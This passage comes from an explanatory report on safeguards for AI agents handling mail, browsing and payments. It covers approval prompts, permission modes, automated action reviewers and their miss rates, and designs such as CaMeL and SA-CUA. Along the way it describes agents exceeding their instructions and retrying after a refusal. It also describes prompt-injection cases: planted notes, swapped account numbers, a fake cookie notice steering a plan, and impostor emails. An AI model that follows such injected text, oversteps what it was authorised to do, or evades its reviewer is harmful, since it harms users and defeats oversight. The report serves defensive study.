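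The simulated tests also have gaps. In early September, Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent incidents, and that its audit had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks. Compaction is most likely to lose an instruction like Yue's during those tasks. Three weeks later, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents for Opus 5.5.

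## Approvals: when the assistant asks and what the user's answer is worth

Even with training and scanning, an assistant may do something its user never wanted, so companies also have it request the user's approval before it takes a particular action. This request is called a confirmation prompt. In the morning-bills routine, one might appear before the assistant sends a message it has written to the electricity company. The user then has a few seconds to notice anything wrong.

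### What users approve

Some approvals cover much more than others. A user who connects a mailbox gives the assistant access to all the mail in it, including messages that arrive later. Approving a plan covers the steps of one task. Confirming an action covers a single email or purchase, and it is the only approval where the user can see exactly what is about to happen.

Sometimes the assistant asks the user to perform a step rather than approve it. Google says Gemini may ask the user to take control of the browser to enter a password or payment details, and tells people not to type these into the task.

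A standing permission lets the assistant take future actions without asking each time. It saves the user the most effort, but the user grants it before knowing what the assistant will later try to do.

### What each assistant asks about

Google says Gemini Spark is designed to ask before it sends communications, changes the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms. Spark also asks before each task that involves browsing. But Google warns that Spark can make mistakes and "do unexpected things". It also warns that Spark chooses which sites to visit and may give them the user's name, contact details, files and preferences.

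The promise and the warning are compatible, but the promise covers less than it seems to. The user reviews a browsing plan at the start, before anyone knows what each site will request. Submitting a form should bring up another prompt, but Google doesn't promise one for every piece of information that Spark shares. "Designed to ask" also describes only what Google intends. If the model has to recognise that a click will complete a purchase, it may not ask when it misreads the page.

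OpenAI says ChatGPT Work users can approve "important actions" and decide when the agent needs their approval. Its launch post doesn't list the actions that count as important.

Whether Claude asks for approval depends mostly on settings, except that it prompts before using a desktop application and before permanently deleting files. Anthropic's safety instructions used to say that Claude always asked before permanent deletion, in any mode. They now say that it asks by default and that this protection doesn't cover computer use, so Claude may delete a folder through a file manager without asking.

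### Claude's three modes

A permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval, which ones software checks, and which run unchecked. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude pauses for the user's answer. In "Automatically approve", or auto mode, software reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without pausing or being checked. Users can also choose a setting for each connector tool, and how an action is handled depends on both the mode and that setting.

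| Setting for the tool | Manually approve | Automatically approve | Skip all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | runs | runs unchecked, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | runs |
| Needs approval | asks the user | runs unless the software check flags it | runs |
| Always ask | asks the user | asks the user | asks the user |
| Blocked | refused | refused | refused |

The names of the settings and modes are a little misleading. A tool set to "Needs approval" needs approval in only one of the three modes, and in manual mode the assistant doesn't ask about a tool the user has set to "Always allow".

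Auto mode is becoming the default for individual subscribers and for small organisations on the Team plan. A subscriber who has never opened the settings may therefore get a software check where Claude would once have asked for approval. Most Enterprise customers still start in manual mode.

"Always ask" is the most useful setting for a tool that sends email, because it applies even when the user has chosen to skip approvals. Anthropic is still rolling it out and says research tasks don't fully support it. It also covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking. If the user later picks "Always allow" for the chosen tool, perhaps in a hurry on a phone, that replaces "Always ask".

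To keep a scheduled task from stalling at such a prompt, the user can edit the task and choose "Allow for all scheduled runs". That one answer then applies to every future run, including when nobody is watching. In the bills routine, this is reasonable for adding calendar entries. The tool that sends email can stay on "Blocked", since the user only wants drafts.

### What "Always allow" now means

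Anthropic has also changed its instructions on how auto mode treats "Always allow". The earlier version said that Claude reviewed each action for safety before it ran. The current one makes an exception for connector tools set to "Always allow", which run without screening unless the connector marks them as destructive. Anthropic may have changed the product or only made the description more accurate. Someone who relied on the earlier wording could have clicked "Always allow" believing that software would still check every use.

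The exception for destructive tools is weaker than it sounds. The connector's operator, who may be dishonest, decides which tools to mark as destructive. Anthropic's example is a tool that deletes data, so a tool that sends email may well be unmarked. If the user has set that tool to "Always allow" and a stranger's message fools Claude, the email will go out without being checked by a person or the action check. The user would be relying on Claude's training and the scanning of incoming text.

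### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

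Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

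The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

Many users remove approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

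For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may be tired. A product that offers "Always allow" after the tenth identical prompt probably does so when the user's judgement is at its worst.

### When people are asked and still say yes

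Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget, went beyond what the user had requested.

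One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in a third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
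| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when prompted they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The people who saw the most prompts were the most careful, so fatigue doesn't explain this. Perhaps people who had chosen to be asked felt protected by the prompt itself. The study can't establish that, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

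In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. This is a concern for auto mode, because a dangerous action may still go ahead even when the software spots it and asks the user.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but could have been welcome. Letting it read private messages is harder to defend, but 35% of the first group and 74% of the third approved it. The session lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or mail, so people might be more careful with their own accounts. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

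### What a prompt has to show

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's earlier instruction.

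The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the fourth prompt, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them with a sentence saying what the file was made from and where it would go.

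Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final improvement, from the log to the connected version, might be due to chance, since the researchers' 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Real users would meet far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and would probably be less alert.

For an assistant with access to mail, a useful approval prompt needs to show who will receive something, what information will be sent, where the request and its contents came from, and whether the user can undo the action. In the bills chain, the assistant drafts a reply telling the flatmate which account number to pay. If it could also send the reply and asked first, both the recipient and the message would look right. If the prompt also showed "This account number came from an email sent by an unknown sender three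 weeks ago", the user would have a reason to stop. A note that the email can't be unsent would give them a reason to check before approving.

The assistant shouldn't write that line itself, because a model fooled by a stranger may describe the number as the company's own. Hossain and colleagues used separate software to record each action and the material that went into each file. If the agent reads three documents and writes a fourth, the record lists all three as possible sources, even if the agent copied from only one. This produces some unnecessary warnings but is less likely to lose track of private data. When the record is incomplete, the software reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe.

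Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Rejecting the whole approach would help when an assistant responds to "no" by trying a slightly different version of the same thing.

Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the connected version and 16 with the short description, and people found the connected version more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests with it, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. If every calendar entry brought up a prompt like this, users would soon stop reading them. Detailed prompts make more sense for messages, payments and deletions, while the assistant makes easily reversible changes without asking.

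### Letting software review the action

In auto mode, the user no longer decides whether to approve most actions. In Anthropic's design for Claude Code, some low-risk actions run straight away. For the rest, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the second model so that they can't persuade it to approve an action. It also withholds the tool results, because a stranger's instructions would enter through them.

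The review has two stages. A quick first check produces only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action at length in a second check. On real work by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. The second check also let through more of the dangerous actions, which Anthropic accepted to avoid constant interruptions.

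When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

OpenAI built Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. A separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox, weighing the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the action's likely effect (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions reach the reviewer, which approves 713. Of the seven it refuses, Codex finds another way to do four and asks the user about three.

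OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who answers approval requests without widening the agent's basic access. ChatGPT Work also uses Auto-review to check important actions taken through connected tools.

The table shows the rates the two companies have published for their coding agents.

| Company | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
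|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by staff | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic | the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | not measured |
| OpenAI | real requests to leave the sandbox | not measured | at most 0.9% |
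| OpenAI | invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | not measured |
| OpenAI | invented prompt injections | 0.7% | not measured |

The low blocking rates make these systems practical. If an assistant takes 20 actions a day and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, that is about 29 wrongly blocked actions a year. Few people would mind an interruption every 12 or 13 days.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is based on only 52 real mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If a user says "clean up my inbox", it isn't obvious how much email the assistant may delete.

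An outside test points to a similar weakness. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary use.

### Software or the user?

Software review compares well with people's actual approval decisions. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that it had let through. It can also check actions while the user is asleep.

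Anthropic also found fewer harmful results with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

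Software review seems to protect users less well than their own careful reading. Anthropic accepts that a user who examines every request would arguably be less protected after switching to auto mode. It recommends closely supervising work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. OpenAI says its own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and it doesn't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

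Outside testing helps, but it only finds the weaknesses that testers look for. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell for attacks that Anthropic never saw. Another commissioned test produced a perfect score before Johann Rehberger's attack succeeded, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these results.

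The reviewer's restricted view also has a drawback. If Claude Cowork's reviewer works like Claude Code's, it can compare the bills instruction with a tool call that forwards a bank statement to a stranger, and detect that the user never asked for it. It would have much more trouble detecting a wrong due date in a calendar entry, because the user did ask for calendar entries and the reviewer can't read the email the date came from. Software review is therefore better at catching unauthorised actions than authorised actions based on false information.

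None of the published rates covers email and calendars, and Anthropic says its August data applies only to Claude Code. For the bills routine, auto mode is probably a better default than a long series of prompts, as long as the few actions that can't be undone still require the user's approval.

### The website's permission

A user can allow an assistant to act on their account, but the website may object. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to have its assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

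In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from shopping on Amazon, even with the user's consent. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon".

The appeals court disagreed on 4 August. According to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The court therefore found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under the federal law and lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how that law applies to such agents.

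On 10 September, an appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

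The August ruling is good news for people who want an assistant to shop for them, but the court decided only whether to keep a temporary ban, on the facts then before it. Comet's assistant worked in the user's browser at the user's direction. A court might see an agent differently if it runs overnight on a company's own computers. The ruling also doesn't require shops to allow agents, so a site may still block the assistant even if the user has approved every step.

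### Other people's information

When a user connects a mailbox, the people who have written to it, such as a flatmate or an accountant, have not agreed to the connection. A confirmation prompt doesn't help them, because only the user sees it.

Hossain and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its context. A friend who emails the user about an illness expects the user to read the email, but may not expect an assistant to mention the illness while planning a dinner or enter it on a restaurant's website as a dietary need. The user could approve that booking in good faith without thinking of the friend's privacy.

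Safeguards can also expose messages from the user's correspondents. When Claude uses a browser or the desktop in auto mode, the software check can receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. If the screenshot shows a friend's message, the user can't consent to sharing it on the friend's behalf.

### Who answers for the result

Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases, the data Claude reads or changes, scheduled tasks and actions on the desktop. Users are also responsible for respecting other websites' terms, including any limits on automated access, though few people who ask an assistant to compare prices will have read those terms.

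This responsibility applies even if the user never saw a prompt. If auto mode wrongly approves an email, the user is still responsible for it under Anthropic's instructions, even though Anthropic's software made the decision. The instructions set out Anthropic's position towards its customers, but they don't determine whether a bank must refund a payment or whether a court would hold the company partly to blame.

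Google is less explicit about liability in its instructions for Spark, but it also leaves much of the supervision to the user. It calls active supervision the most important protection and says its own safeguards aren't meant to replace it. That advice is reasonable for someone watching a purchase, but it fits poorly with a product people buy to avoid supervising tasks themselves.

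## Limits on what the assistant can reach and do

A limit built into software works whether or not anyone is supervising. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends building agents so that an attacker who misleads one still can't achieve much. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the company's computer system limits how much the worker can refund each customer.

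OpenAI looks for a source and a sink to find where limits are needed. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The morning-bills routine has to read the mailbox because the bills arrive there, so the mailbox remains a source and most of the useful limits apply to the sinks.

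### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Ordinary software often has far more access than that. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

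An assistant that can both save drafts and send email may pick the wrong tool even when nobody is attacking it. Removing the sending tool is more reliable than telling the model not to use it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege at five levels, which would look like this in the bills routine:

- **Tools:** the assistant has no tool for sending email.
- **Calls:** it can use the calendar only after it has found a bill.
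- **Inputs:** it can add events only to a calendar kept for bills.
- **Data:** a mail search returns the sender, amount and due date, but not the whole message.
- **Delegation:** a helper agent that reads attachments can't use the calendar.

Consumer settings mostly control which tools are available. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), company administrators can also restrict the inputs that an agent's tools accept. A similar consumer setting could, for example, let an assistant email only a flatmate, which would be much safer than letting it email anyone.

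### What the ordinary limits stop

Read-only access prevents the assistant from deleting mail or moving an appointment. In the bills routine, it would also prevent the assistant from adding calendar entries. It does little to protect privacy, since ShadowLeak needed no write tools.

Which company enforces the limit also matters. If the user's token allows only reading, Microsoft rejects an attempt to send email even if Anthropic's software has a flaw. But Claude's connector for personal Microsoft accounts comes with write tools, so a user who sets the sending tool to "Blocked" relies on Anthropic's software to prevent sending.

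A Claude session in the cloud can reach only the local folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. The folder limit protects the rest of the disk, but within connected folders Claude can read, change and permanently delete files, and Anthropic's servers process any file it opens. Keeping a separate folder for Claude takes little effort beyond copying files into it.

Claude's software refuses any request to use an app on its blocklist. Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms. Blocking a bank's app doesn't necessarily block its website, so a user who wants to keep Claude away from the bank has to restrict the browser too.

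Logged-out browsing stops a hostile page from using the assistant to act on the user's accounts. OpenAI recommended it in Atlas for tasks such as holiday research. A logged-out assistant can still rely on a false review or type something from the conversation into a form. It can't fetch a bill that requires a login.

Isolated cloud machines protect the user's computer. Claude's temporary cloud environments, for example, can't reach the user's home network. But Anthropic warns that isolation limits where Claude's code runs and "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Claude can still read a stranger's email through a connector and reply to it. The ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent attacks leaked data from OpenAI's own servers.

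Controls on outgoing network traffic can prevent code from contacting an unknown server, but they can also break code that needs to download something. Anthropic's setting doesn't apply to web search, web fetch, MCP connectors or Claude in Chrome. Even if a user blocks all outside sites for Claude's code, Claude could still enter the contents of a bill in a web form. Web fetch can open only search results and addresses the user has shared.

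Even a complete network filter would leave a gap if the assistant is allowed to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can then make the assistant put private data in a plausible message. The filter would treat this as ordinary mail.

### How Chrome limits an agent

Google Chrome combines several kinds of limits. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that extends the same-origin policy to an agent working across several sites.

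Suppose a user asks Gemini to add the ingredients for a recipe to a shopping basket. The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes the sites it needs. A separate gating function selects the ones relevant to the task. It puts the recipe site on a read-only list, so Gemini can read it, and the shop on a read-writable list, so Gemini can also click and type there. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't show it to the model.

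The gating function doesn't read web pages, so an instruction hidden in the recipe can't directly make it add the user's bank. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. That check should block an address like the one used in ShadowLeak, which had a stolen name added to the end.

Before each action, another model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner can try something else or return control to the user. Parker says web content can't poison the critic directly. An attacker may still influence it indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses what to propose.

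Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never gets direct access to the saved passwords. Chrome also tries to pause before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable list. Early in 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for theft between sites, so the simpler version may not have fully protected against it. Parker gives no attack success rates, though Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through the boundaries.

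Site limits help least when everything an attacker needs is on one site. A webmail page contains private messages, strangers' text and a send button, so an agent allowed to use the page has access to all three. *SPIDES* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a related defence, SOP-Guard, which asks the user to approve improper transfers between sites but doesn't track whether untrusted content influenced a request it allows. In Chrome, the critic might catch a request to forward a bank statement, but it would be less likely to catch a wrong account number in a reply the user asked for.

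### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can turn off many of the sinks with one setting, Lockdown Mode. OpenAI launched it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes the company as saying that the rollout included the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. As of early December, OpenAI says only that the mode "may be available" to eligible personal accounts. Users who have it can find it in the security settings.

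ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode disables agent mode and deep research. ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds, so no request reaches an attacker's server. It also can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and users can't approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes to connected services when these conflict with its protections. Bank links and shopping agents don't work at all.

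These restrictions would have blocked the routes that ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used to send data out. Willison likes them mainly because they don't depend on a model recognising an attack. He also observes that if ChatGPT needs this mode, its default settings can't be robust against a determined attacker.

A user in Lockdown Mode gives up most of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. The bills routine probably couldn't run, since it needs live mail and has to change a calendar. Lockdown Mode is better suited to a conversation about a medical letter or a legal dispute. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more practical but also easy to switch off in a hurry.

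According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, memory and file uploads still work when the mode is on, and Codex keeps its network access. A hostile file can still lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. If a user uploads a fake invoice and its false account number ends up in memory, Lockdown Mode won't remove it. The list of disabled features doesn't include ChatGPT Work, dots or scheduled tasks by name, so people who use those would need to check how the mode affects them.

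### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Most of the limits above check one action at a time. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't enough, because an agent could read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, even though each step is permitted. To prevent this, the software has to follow the data from step to step.

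Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

Suppose the user asks, "Find the due date in the latest email from my electricity company and put it in my calendar." The privileged model sees this request and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

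```
mail = latest_email(sender="electricity company")
due  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the due date?", mail, type=Date)
add_event(title="Electricity bill", date=due)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which has to return a date. If the email also contains an instruction to forward a bank statement, that instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model has no tool for forwarding anything. The program has no line for forwarding the statement either, and nothing in the email can add one.

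The quarantined model could still return a false value, and the original two-model design didn't deal with this. In DeepMind's example, a user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute their own address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs and their labels against a rule. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. If the address came from an unverified message, the software can ask the user first. The labels provide a reliable record of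 whose words influenced the action, which Norm Hardy's rule for the confused deputy requires.

How well the rules work depends on how well people write them. For example, a rule that accepts any date for a calendar entry will accept a false one. DeepMind acknowledges that users would have to specify and maintain their own rules, and that frequent questions could tire them.

The rules also apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. This can enforce requirements such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed". In the bills routine, a similar rule could require every bill the assistant finds to end up in the calendar or the morning summary.

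### How well CaMeL works

DeepMind wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do chores with email, banking and similar tools while reading planted instructions. In a later test reported in *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the paper's main comparison, an unprotected agent running the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 68 of the 97, and about 31% of the attacks on it succeeded. Ma and Schmid were promoting their own system, which completed 59 tasks and let four attacks succeed. Even so, their result suggests that CaMeL's protection can make an agent much less useful.

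CaMeL works least well on open-ended requests. If a user asks an assistant to "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the instructions are in the email, so the privileged model can't write a plan without reading it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that rewrites its attacks after seeing which ones succeed. Attacks worked much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content the agent would read. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks got past it 28% of the time. Some defences that restrict what the agent may do held up better.

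Planning is harder for computer use because the privileged model has to plan clicks without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have this model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed login. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo.

The researchers report that a protected version of a leading model kept up to 57% of its performance. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) in a single attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

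An attacker can also choose which of the plan's existing branches the assistant follows, which the researchers call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that a step meant to dismiss such notices opened the attacker's website. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and having a second model check, but attacks got past both.

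### Newer designs for computer use

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that lets the planning model see part of the screen. It hides everything by default and reveals only the parts that an outsider probably can't change, such as a program's menus. A quarantined model reads the rest.

If the planner needs a value from the hidden part, SA-CUA first checks that it matches an independent source, such as the user's contact book for an email address. The text the value came from has no influence on the comparison, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't use it to approve a value of their own choosing.

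The table shows the results when GPT-5.6-Luna did the planning.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped values that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed despite swapped values | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

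SA-CUA is more useful than the earlier design, but it still can't do a third of the desktop tasks and nearly half of the web tasks that an unprotected agent can do. Some of those tasks, such as buying a laptop that meets a condition mentioned only in the seller's description, depend on information that nothing else can confirm. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still put private information in a public post.

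The swapped-value attacks resemble the false account number in the bills chain. In a separate test of ten difficult attacks, two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with its standard safeguards on. In both, an impostor using an email address that resembled a colleague's asked for a sales report, and Sonnet 5 sent it. None of the ten succeeded against Claude Opus 5.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach by Google researchers. The system writes a small program for each action before reading any untrusted content, instead of planning the whole task in advance. If the user wants to copy a customer review into a product's description, the program fixes the action and the field, so the review supplies the text to type but can't redirect it to the title field.

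In tests without attacks, covering 400 web tasks each run five times with three models, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL's computer-use version. The mathematical argument for Secure-CUA's security assumes that the trustworthy parts of a page have already been identified. SA-CUA had to identify them itself, and in a test of this step with GPT-5.6-Luna, it hid more than half of them.

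Secure-CUA would stop an email from changing where the assistant types, but if the user asks the assistant to copy an account number from that email, it will copy the number even if it is false. SA-CUA's independent check is better suited to catching a false number, provided the user has a trusted record to check against.

Both are research systems. Parker says Chrome's critic draws partly on CaMeL. Chrome's planner still reads web pages, though, so Chrome doesn't have the same separation.

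### Spending limits and payment mandates

Like the cap on refunds, a spending limit holds however convincing the attacker is. A repeated task needs a limit on total spending over a period as well as on each payment. With only a $50 limit per payment, an hourly task could spend $36,000 in 30 days. A prepaid card with little money on it provides much of the same protection.

OpenAI lets companies cap the credits their workspace agents use, although as of April 2026 it offered no separate cap for each agent. Those credits pay for running the agents, so the cap wouldn't stop an agent from placing an expensive order.

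Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user has authorised in a mandate. A mandate might cover one basket at a stated price, or set conditions for a later purchase. It carries a digital signature, made with a secret key, that lets others check who signed it and whether it has changed. Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* reported in May 2026 that Google planned to let Spark buy things through AP2 in the coming months, with users still approving high-stakes actions.

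SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's system, ties each approval to one exact action. Suppose an agent asks to send an invoice to a particular address. Trusted software, separate from the model, computes a code from the recipient, the invoice version and the other details, and the approval applies only to that code. Before sending the invoice, another program recomputes the code. If the agent has changed the recipient, the codes don't match and the program refuses the request. It also refuses approvals that are too old or already used.

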